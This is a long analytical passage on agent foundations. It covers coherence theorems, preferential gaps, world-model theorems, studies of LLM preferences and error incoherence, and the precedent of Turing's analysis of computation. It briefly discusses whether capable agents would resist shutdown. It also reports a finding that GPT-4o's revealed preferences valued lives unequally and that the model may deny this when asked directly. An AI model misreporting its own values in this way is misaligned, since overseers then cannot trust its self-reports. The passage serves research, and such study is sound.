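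The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the best outcome is 100 and the worst is nothing, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent between 40 for certain and some chance of winning 100. If that chance is 55%, the utility of 40 is 0.55. Independence then lets us replace 40 with a 55% chance of 100 inside any gamble, so a coin toss between 40 and 100 must be as good to the agent as a 77.5% chance of 100 (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1). An agent that prefers a 75% chance of 100 to this coin toss violates at least one of the axioms.

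The Allais choices break independence. In both pairs, the chooser compares an 11% chance of 1 million with a 10% chance of 5 million. The pairs differ only in whether the remaining 89% brings 1 million or nothing, which shouldn't matter under independence.

The theorem connects two descriptions of the same preferences. It gives no reason to think that any real agent fits either description, and it includes nothing about losses, traders or capable agents. Using it to make a prediction about machines requires two more premises: that an agent which breaks any of the axioms will sometimes accept an avoidable loss, and that sufficiently capable agents won't accept avoidable losses.

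Other theorems help less than people sometimes suppose. The bookmaker's argument about incoherent credences concerns only beliefs, so it can't show that an agent's preferences must take any particular form. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem deals with avoidable losses. It shows that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of non-zero probabilities if and only if no other policy is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences between results are complete and transitive.

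### Everything maximises something

Shah attacked the argument in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, by pointing out that any behaviour, even that of a stopped clock, maximises some utility function if the function can apply to whole histories of what the agent does and what happens to it. For example, we can give a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent in the money pump swaps A for C, C for B and B for A and pays 3, and a utility of 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the highest possible utility.

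The theorems still hold if outcomes are defined as whole histories. Having A at two different times then counts as two different outcomes, so an agent that pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A hasn't returned to where it started. But on this definition, the conclusion that capable agents maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour, so nobody can use it to predict that they will pursue goals, gather resources or resist being switched off.

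A defender can avoid this by restricting what the agent cares about, for instance to the items and money it has at the end. Then nothing the agent cares about can justify paying 3 to get A back. But this restriction assumes that the agent cares about results and not about how it behaves along the way, which is most of what the argument set out to prove. Shah accepts that there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but he doesn't think coherence is one of them. The plainest reason is that people will pay for machines that get things done.

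Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that coherence still matters for an agent that already has goals of some kind, because it has its own reason to repair any inconsistency that hinders those goals. That seems right for such agents. An agent that wants money and notices the money pump will want to get out of it, but one that merely likes swapping things won't.

### Preferences with gaps

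In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed a different premise, completeness. He accepts that cyclic preferences can leave an agent worse off. He thinks people overlook the completeness assumption because any agent that faces a choice has to choose something.

A woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. She may well still prefer neither if the Lisbon employer offers an extra 100 a year, even though she prefers the higher Lisbon offer to the original one. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two jobs. If she were indifferent, the extra 100 would make her prefer Lisbon. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the two Lisbon offers different numbers and give Oslo the same number as each of them.

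She could be exploited if she swapped the better Lisbon offer for Oslo and then swapped Oslo for the worse Lisbon offer. She doesn't mind either swap, but nothing in her preferences forces her to make both. Thornley suggests that she follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up Lisbon with the extra 100, she refuses Lisbon without it, so no series of trades of this kind can leave her worse off.

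The rule also never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she gives up A, knowing that she will then have to choose between B and C. She would do this only if at least one of them, say C, was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires her to take C. That would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, which we have ruled out. The proof assumes that her definite preferences are transitive and that she knows in advance which trades she will face.

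In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. He also answers rules like Thornley's by arguing that a rational agent should consider only the options still open to it, not those it gave up earlier. That may be a good principle for judging people, but Thornley replies that the coherence argument is supposed to predict what machines will do, and a machine can easily remember what it turned down.

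One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was plainly wrong, because the theorems exist, and that Thornley needed a more compelling attack on completeness. The disagreement over the title is largely about what counts as a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky counts any result of roughly the form "if you don't harm yourself in this way, your choices are consistent in that way", which would include Shah's small theorem. Thornley means a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of losses, and none of the theorems people usually cite does this.

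Wentworth's work offers a better reply. He had proposed treating an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto, and in 2023 he and David Lorell argued that such a committee would gain by making bargains. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two proposals comes up. One would make the first member 10 units better off and the second member 1 unit worse off, and the other would do the reverse. If each member vetoes whatever makes it worse off, neither proposal will pass. If they agree beforehand to accept either proposal, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. A committee that makes enough of these bargains will behave like a single agent with complete preferences.

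This gives an agent with gaps a reason to close them, but only where it can foresee the bargain and commit to it. Thornley's position requires only that some capable agents will keep a few gaps and manage them sensibly. The opposing view requires that training or reflection will close nearly all of them, which is harder to show, and no theorem has established it.

### Yudkowsky's broader claim

Yudkowsky doesn't rest his case on the exact wording of any theorem. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked him what a person's utility function is supposed to apply to. Yudkowsky said that to understand the idea as he did, people would have to work through a few dozen cases in which someone's choices seem to violate expected utility, and find how each could be exploited to take that person's money. He thought an agent will lose money this way unless it gives some numerical weight to the different ways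 events might go and uses those weights to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

Ngo gave the example of an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as a means to some outcome, whether or not the agent sees it that way. Ngo pointed out that people often don't experience their moral instincts, such as the one against killing, as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said this showed only that people are bad at seeing the structure of their own minds.

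That reply makes the claim hard to refute because, as Shah pointed out, a clever enough observer can find a goal that fits any behaviour. The claim still has content because Yudkowsky adds the premise that the pattern is simple. People evolved to run around the savanna, but they also went to the Moon. He thinks they could do this because a simple idea explains why the large and untidy brain works, and simple ideas carry over to new situations. So his argument requires that success on a wide range of new problems comes mainly from one pattern of weighing outcomes and their probabilities, rather than from a large collection of partial skills.

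Ngo doubted that the abstraction would describe messy reality so well, and pressed for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky instead offered a prediction about the future. If people train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to value some outcomes more than others, treat some futures as more likely than others, and roughly multiply value by likelihood when its plans compete for resources. They never agreed on how much the lack of confirmed predictions mattered.

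### Selection theorems

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme to find selection theorems, which show that any agent that performs well enough in some class of environments must have a certain structure. The programme moves away from the focus on sure losses. "Selection" can mean evolution, training or a market, and the structure might be a utility function, a model of the world, or a division into parts.

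One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, an old result about betting. Take a repeated bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time. An agent that maximises its expected money stakes everything every time, because each 1 it stakes returns 1.2 on average. After ten rounds it has a 99.4% chance of being broke. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its money stakes a fifth each time, and in the long run its money grows by about 2% a round. Both agents are coherent, and neither would fall for a money pump. But after a few hundred rounds, almost no agents of the first kind would survive. So selection can favour one utility function over another, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't do. What selection favours depends on the environment, since an agent that could bet only once would have no such reason for caution.

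The best-known theorem about the need for a model of the world is from 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this theorem proves little. It shows, under strong assumptions, that the regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treat that fixed response as a model, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as one.

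### What general agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger result. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, chooses between at least two actions, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A "world model" here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

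The agent receives goals from outside. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop at some point, then press the switch and have the machine start", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, for instance, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible.

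The proof works by giving the agent goals that force it to reveal what it has learned. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light with a probability of 0.3. We ask the agent to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the light comes on at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds when the light comes on more than k times. The light has a 38% chance of coming on at most twice and a 65% chance of coming on at most three times, so a perfect agent presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. An observer can estimate the probability as about 3 in 10 from where the agent switches, without looking inside it. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete model.

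For an agent that is merely good, the estimate P̂ of a probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.007 takes goals about a hundred times as deep. Agents that manage only short goals therefore need only a rough model, and may know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action.

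They tested the method on agents trained by random wandering in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. Even so, as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, the recovered model's average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem needs no axioms of rationality, which makes it more useful for this question than a result like Leonard Savage's. In 1954, Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from sufficiently consistent preferences. But as Richens and colleagues observe, it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their own method recovers the true probabilities, so a successful agent must have acquired them somehow.

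But the ideal agent, an expected-utility maximiser, has both beliefs and preferences, and this theorem covers only something like beliefs. The agent pursues whatever goal it is given and needn't want anything of its own. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Even a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say clearly that they have proved the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it.

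Santiago Cifuentes, of the agent foundations group Dovetail Research, has since removed two of the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), he allows the agent to act at random and to have an incomplete view of its surroundings. The random agent must do more than half as well as a perfect one, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting the light several times in a row and missing it several times in a row.

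Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of his result: even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must know how the world works. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Since there is no deadline, it can do as well as possible by pressing the right button and then moving at random, and only the first press requires judgement. Cifuentes adds that the conclusion fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and might fail if the agent had a deadline. The goals work rather like exam questions about probability, which makes it less surprising that an agent that chooses the right button must know the answers.

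People who cite the result often leave out these qualifications. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models trained to simulate an agent's surroundings, cites a 2025 proof of this claim as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and presents world modelling as a missing piece of current research on language-model agents. But if the theorem applies to a capable agent, that agent already has a world model, however its makers trained it. Experiments are needed to show whether training one separately would also help.

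### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, a critic asked how well the term "agent" describes the AI models people want to control. The term fits humans in some respects but not in others. The critic thought that distinguishing these respects might be the most important thing the field could do, and that it would take data.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

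The answers varied, so the researchers fitted a utility function with some noise in it. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the more the model behaves as though it had a utility function.

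A utility function predicted the preferences of larger models better, and those preferences contained fewer cycles. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, compared with less than 1% in the largest models. The researchers then included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models grew, the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, and that people should study and control those value systems directly.

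This is roughly the pattern Yudkowsky predicted, and it is better evidence for him than anything available in 2021. But the method makes models look more consistent than they are. A model that always picked whichever option came first would reverse its choice on every pair when the order was swapped, yet averaging over the two orders would record it as indifferent. The test also can't detect Thornley's gaps, because a model must answer "A" or "B" and the researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. To find a gap, they would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still had no clear preference.

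The answers may also depend on how people ask. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and noted that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. They treat the pattern of choices as the model's real values. One could equally conclude that the model has no settled view and that each method of questioning produces its own answer. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the cultural preferences leading models express shift with the format of the question.

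Models' answers to open questions are more telling than their choices between A and B. The researchers asked, for example, which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but an ideal agent would do it every time.

### Errors that don't add up to a goal

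In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) approached the question by studying the mistakes AI models make. They examined whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or by doing different things each time.

The researchers used a measure from statistics that splits a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the truth, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 and a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, so it scores 0 for error-incoherence, while the second's is all variance, so it scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this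 measure suited to probabilities.

The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts were also much more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

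Size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that does nothing but minimise a quantity step by step. As the networks grew, variance came to dominate their errors. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

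But variance can make up a rising share of a model's error even as its behaviour becomes less erratic. If a model's bias contributes 6 to its error and its variance 4, its incoherence is 40%. If a better model reduces these to 1 and 2, its incoherence is 67%, though its variance has halved. The consistency of a system's errors also doesn't show whether it has a goal. A student who badly wants to pass may guess differently each time she meets a question she can't answer, while one who has misread the textbook will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing anything. The models in the experiment date from the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones may fail differently.

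The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues asked short questions with one-letter answers. Hägele and colleagues found inconsistency over long chains of reasoning and action, but in their experiments, too, larger models became more consistent on easy questions. The coherence argument is mainly about plans of that length, so consistent one-letter answers support it rather weakly.

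### Where does the consistency come from?

If a model's choices came close enough to satisfying the four axioms, a utility function would describe those choices, however the model produced them. There is also some sign of a corresponding structure inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula, and more accurately in larger models. But this doesn't show that the models use those utilities to choose.

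The coherence argument also claims that agents become consistent because inconsistency makes them worse off. Nobody ran a money pump on these models, and their training probably never penalised them for preferring A to B, B to C and C to A among things as unrelated as parrots and property rights. It is more likely that they became consistent by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which agrees about what is good and bad. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training data explains why the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow.

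Their results on patience support the same conclusion. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. An agent that discounts the future by the same percentage each month never changes its mind merely because time has passed. As models grew, constant discounting fitted their choices worse, and a hyperbolic curve, which also describes human impatience, fitted better. On one such curve, a sum that arrives in t months is worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.1t. An agent with this curve takes $1,000 now over $1,200 in three months, which is worth only $923 to it. If both payments are two years further off, they are worth $294 and $324, so it prefers the larger one. If it kept the same curve as the date approached, a trader could charge it a small fee today to switch to the later payment, and another fee in two years to switch back.

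## Is the research mathematics or conceptual analysis?

In their dispute over the coherence argument, Shah, Thornley and Yudkowsky in effect disagree about which mathematical object to call an agent. Altair thinks the whole field has this problem. He argues in *Agent foundations* (August 2025) that researchers are trying to understand something in the world by almost wholly mathematical means, but don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

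Altair thinks mathematics can take researchers a long way because agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. Two and three make five whether you use fingers, an abacus or a microchip, and studying the device won't teach you more arithmetic. Chemistry is different, because everyday experience fits many theories of matter and only experiments can narrow them down. But people have spent their whole lives among agents, and Altair believes the answers he wants follow from what he already knows, much as axioms settle whether a conjecture is true.

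The study of idealised rational agents is close to what philosophers call conceptual analysis, which means working out what a concept involves by thinking about real and imaginary cases of it. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how fields acquire a paradigm, Alex_Altair said that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science. But mathematicians can usually start from existing definitions.

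### Why a proof can't choose the definition

A proof shows what follows from a definition, and it would be valid even if nothing in the world fitted that definition. In Euclid's geometry, the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, but on the surface of a globe they add up to more. Someone who walks from the North Pole to the equator, follows the equator a quarter of the way round the globe and walks straight back to the Pole traces a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published a geometry in which the angles add up to less than 180 degrees, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that it is consistent if Euclid's is. So mathematicians couldn't prove that physical space was Euclidean. That question required measurement, and since 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity has used a geometry that isn't Euclid's.

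The contributor who compared agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry was happy to explore a strange world for its own sake, and wasn't sure the work should have any connection with the risks of AI. Proof is enough for that purpose, but not for Altair, who says his whole aim is to reduce those risks. He is fairly sure that there are natural concepts such as "corrigible agents", meaning agents that let people correct them. He hopes to define these concepts exactly and prove theorems that help people build such agents.

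One of his readers showed how hard it could be to define corrigibility. An empty Python command prompt already follows anyone's instructions, provided they are written in Python. It seems to lack something that a corrigible AI ought to have, but the reader couldn't say where to draw the line between a neat language feature and a corrigible AI. We can't settle that with a theorem, because nobody can prove anything about corrigible agents in general until the line has been drawn.

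Altair doesn't claim to have drawn it either. After a little over three years of work, he had no theory that made strong claims, and he expected to need a few more years. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality well enough, and that even more work gets thrown away before it becomes a theorem than after.

### What a person can calculate by rule

Altair uses the theory of computation as a precedent. People calculated for thousands of years without an exact definition of calculating, and mostly didn't need one. A mathematician can show that a method exists for solving a problem by producing it, but showing that there is none requires a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

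In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method for deciding whether any given formula in a standard system of logic is provable. Logicians used "method" to mean a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow to the end with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example, but the condition "without any insight" is vague.

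In 1936 a "computer" was still a person who did calculations for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Turing asked which features of that person's work are essential. He assumed that the computer writes symbols in squares, as in a child's exercise book, and can tell apart only finitely many symbols. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once and shift her attention only a limited distance at a time. Her next step depends only on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.

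Turing then described a machine that reads and writes one square at a time on a paper tape, and argued that it could do anything this person could do, though more slowly. He answered the possible objection that a state of mind is richer than any setting of a machine by pointing out that she could stop after any step and leave a note saying how to carry on. If she can resume using only the note and the symbols on the paper, nothing else about her state of mind affects the result.

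To add 2 and 3, such a machine might start with 11+111 on its tape. It moves right until it finds the plus sign, replaces it with a 1, moves to the end and erases the last 1, leaving 11111.

Alonzo Church had two other definitions, which look different. In the lambda calculus, all calculation is substitution. The number 2 is a rule that turns f and x into f(f(x)), and 3 is a rule that turns them into f(f(f(x))). To add 2 and 3, we apply the rule for 3 to f and x, then the rule for 2 to f and the result, which gives f(f(f(f(f(x))))), or 5. His second definition, recursive functions, builds each answer out of simpler ones. Addition needs only two equations, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. They reduce 2 + 3 to (2 + 2) + 1, and so on down to 2 + 0.

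Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that the three definitions cover the same functions of whole numbers. Many later definitions have also proved equivalent. Kurt Gödel thought this was largely why the concept mattered. A statement is provable only in some particular system, whereas a computable function is computable whichever system we choose. The definition allowed Church and Turing each to show that no method solves the decision problem.

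### Between a theorem and a definition

Their argument depends on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every method of this kind. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions by rote. But the thesis connects an exact notion with an informal one, and logicians don't generally regard it as a theorem.

Church presented his version as a definition. Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Turing wrote that every argument for his own version was fundamentally an appeal to intuition. He later described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition", and said that propaganda suited it better than proof.

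The definitions agree, but Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions could all be wrong together. A plausible definition had already failed in the 1920s. It equated the calculable functions with the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can calculate when the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost every other function people learn at school. But in 1928 Ackermann found a function that isn't primitive recursive, even though anyone can calculate it by rule, given enough time.

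A similar function uses a series of operations, each of which repeats the one before: adding, multiplying, taking powers, building towers of powers, and so on. Its nth value is the nth operation applied to n and n. The first three values are 1 + 1 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3³ = 27, and the fourth has about 8 × 10^153 digits. Each operation needs one more loop inside the others, so no program with a fixed number of these loops can calculate every value of the function.

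The agreement between Church's two definitions didn't convince Gödel. Church reported in 1935 that Gödel found his proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel seems to have accepted it only after reading Turing's analysis, which he then called correct beyond any doubt. Turing's account of a person working with pencil and paper persuaded him. The logician Robin Gandy called Turing's paper "a paradigm of philosophical analysis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*.

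People still try to prove the Church-Turing thesis. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of it from four axioms about computation, and Saul Kripke derived it from the assumption that every calculation is a deduction that standard logic can express. But a sceptic can ask whether axioms of this kind describe calculation properly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Gödel later doubted Turing's premise that the number of states of mind must be finite, because a mind keeps developing as someone uses it.

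Altair's precedent contains both the mathematics and the conceptual analysis he describes. The equivalence results and the answer to Hilbert's question are mathematics, but Turing used conceptual analysis to get from "following a rule" to a machine with a tape.

### Do definitions of agency agree?

If agency is like computation, independent attempts to define it should end up picking out the same things. So far they don't.

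Two other definitions are useful for comparison. In 2020 Alex Flint described an "optimising system" as one that heads for the same small set of states from many starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails that test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The engineer who designed the thermostat passes, because they would have noticed the difference and changed the design.

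The table applies four tests to three simple systems.

| Test | Ball rolling into a bowl | Thermostat | Trained chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It heads for the same few states despite disturbances (Flint) | Yes | Yes, together with the room | Yes, against weaker players |
| It would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, if we count its training |
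| It achieves a wide range of goals almost as well as possible (Richens and colleagues) | No | No | No |

No two rows match. The definitions could still all be correct, because they may describe different concepts. Flint was defining optimisation, while Richens and colleagues were defining a *general* agent. If so, "agent" covers several concepts, and a theorem about one may not apply to the others. One contributor lists five existing models of an agent, rejects them all and offers a sixth. Another has called for a monograph that would set out the different properties people call "coherence" and work out which are equivalent. Church, Kleene and Turing showed that their definitions of computation were equivalent within months of the definitions appearing.

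The theory of belief comes closer. Three arguments lead to the laws of probability: the bookmaker's argument, the argument from accuracy, and a derivation that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946 from a few requirements on consistent reasoning. This agreement is impressive, but all three depend on the assumption that the reasoner knows every logical truth, which is the flaw that logical induction was meant to repair and a good example of the systematic error Kreisel had in mind.

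AIXI is less absolute than computability, too, since its probabilities depend on the choice of programming language.

### Is computation a special case?

The critic who wrote the longest reply to Altair suspected that computation is "sort of a one-off", an informal idea that happened to have a beautiful formal version. People remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, so anyone who chooses computation as the precedent is assuming that agency is also one of the lucky cases.

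Another reader, aysja, answered that many basic scientific ideas came from thinking rather than from experiments, such as Einstein's work on simultaneity, Shannon's theory of information, and Schrödinger's prediction, made before anyone knew the structure of DNA, that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that this conflates philosophy with mathematics. Philosophy, which includes thought experiments, is necessary for making sense of what we observe, but mathematics can give an impression of certainty that isn't justified until somebody shows that the model suits the problem. The critic added that experimenters later tested and corrected the theories on aysja's list.

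Turing's case supports the critic's distinction, though perhaps not the critic's conclusion. People could be certain, without an experiment, that a clerk has finitely many states of mind, because they could check Turing's argument against their own experience of doing sums. Whether this kind of argument would work for agents depends on how well ordinary experience of people and animals prepares anyone to think about unfamiliar machines, and the critic's doubts about that seem reasonable.

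However, the idea of a random sequence has also acquired an exact theory, though mathematicians agree less about its boundaries than about those of computation. Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966 that an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Other mathematicians proposed that no program should be able to shorten any opening stretch of the sequence by more than some fixed number of bits. (The binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print as many of them as we like, so they aren't random in this sense.) A third proposal was that no gambler using a suitably computable strategy should be able to win unlimited money by betting on the digits. By the early 1970s Claus-Peter Schnorr and others had shown that the three definitions pick out the same sequences. But Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's tests demanded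 too much, and the narrower set of tests he preferred defines a different class of sequences. Mathematicians now study several kinds of randomness. Agency could easily turn out the same way, with a few exact concepts and no agreement that one of them is the right one.

Mateusz Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computer science clarifying, but thought the theory of agents might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results and have to observe or simulate much of the rest. His example was Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's use of energy grows roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber noticed this surprising pattern in measurements in the 1930s, so Geoffrey West and colleagues already knew what to derive when, in 1997, they derived the law from the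 geometry of branching networks such as blood vessels. Bagiński thinks the form the theory of agents will take is an open question that only experience can settle.

### What Turing was trying to do

Altair also wrote that Turing wasn't doing mathematics for its own sake in 1936, but wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers of *Agent foundations* doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed his theory to solve Hilbert's problem, and Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident.

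The readers were probably right. Turing learned of the problem in 1935 from Max Newman's lectures in Cambridge and worked on it alone until the following April. *Turing’s Pre-War Analog Computers*, a historical article, quotes Hodges as saying there is "not a shred of direct evidence" that Turing was then thinking of constructing his universal machine, which can imitate all the others, though Hodges suspects the idea may have been at the back of Turing's mind.

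Accounts differ on whether Turing's universal machine was purely theoretical. Newman wrote in 1954 that it was "entirely theoretical in purpose", but that Turing was already interested in building something like it. Jack Copeland goes further and argues that Turing described a solid machine with wheels and levers. Turing did use those words in a short French summary, but in the paper itself he treats a printed symbol as a set of points in a square and imagines an infinite supply of ink. Before the war he also worked on two real calculating devices, and there is no sign that the universal machine helped with either. In 1945, while designing an electronic computer, he noted that keeping everything on one tape would be impractical, because the time needed to reach an item grows in proportion to the amount stored. According to Haigh (2014), other people later took the 1936 paper from mathematical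 logic and made it a foundation of computer science.

Turing's work shows that someone can analyse an informal concept without experiments, and that the result may become enormously useful. But he didn't set out to make a technology work by first clarifying a concept. He was trying to answer a precise question, the decision problem, which would have remained open unless his definition covered every possible method. Researchers in agent foundations mostly lack a question like this to determine how good their definitions must be.

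One question in the field is whether any highly capable agent will let people switch it off. Proving that none will requires a definition of an agent that includes every machine that might be a counterexample, whereas one good design would be enough to prove that some will.

Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's day, about a century before Turing, could have worked out the nature of computation if the world had depended on it. He doesn't think Archimedes could have, because Archimedes had never come across the idea of a computing machine. But Babbage's contemporaries had no modern logic, and logicians found the question that required understanding computation, so even with a strong motive, people in Babbage's day might not have known what to ask.

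### Fish without whales

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this sort of work *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. People once used "fish" for most things that live in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the animals it groups together have far more in common. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, and also exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. A concept is fruitful if it lets people state many general laws or prove many theorems. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

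Turing's definition of computability does well on all four of Carnap's criteria for a good explication: similarity to the original concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The expected-utility maximiser is exact and fairly simple, and economists have found it fruitful. It does badly on similarity because, depending on how we define outcomes, it either includes a stopped clock or excludes most people. Logical induction is a good explication of reasonable uncertainty about mathematics by these criteria, since many of the properties people wanted follow from one short criterion.

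Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept doesn't want to hear about a scientific one, any more than someone who sighs that he doesn't understand the human heart wants a physiology textbook. Carnap could reply that the ordinary concept often causes the trouble.

Changing the subject is riskier in AI safety than it was in zoology, where excluding whales from the fish hurt nobody. Suppose researchers choose a definition of "agent" that makes for elegant theorems, and prove that every agent of a certain type is safe to switch off. If the definition leaves out some machines that pursue goals in a muddled way, the theorem doesn't show that those machines are safe. Carnap allowed a new concept to differ considerably from the old one for the sake of fruitfulness, but doing so here could be a mistake.

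### Deconfusion

MIRI's own aim, deconfusion, is more modest. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, explained it in a November 2018 research update, using infinity as an example. As a child he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of 20 Soares was no longer confused, even though he lacked Georg Cantor's ability, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others worked out in the 19th century.

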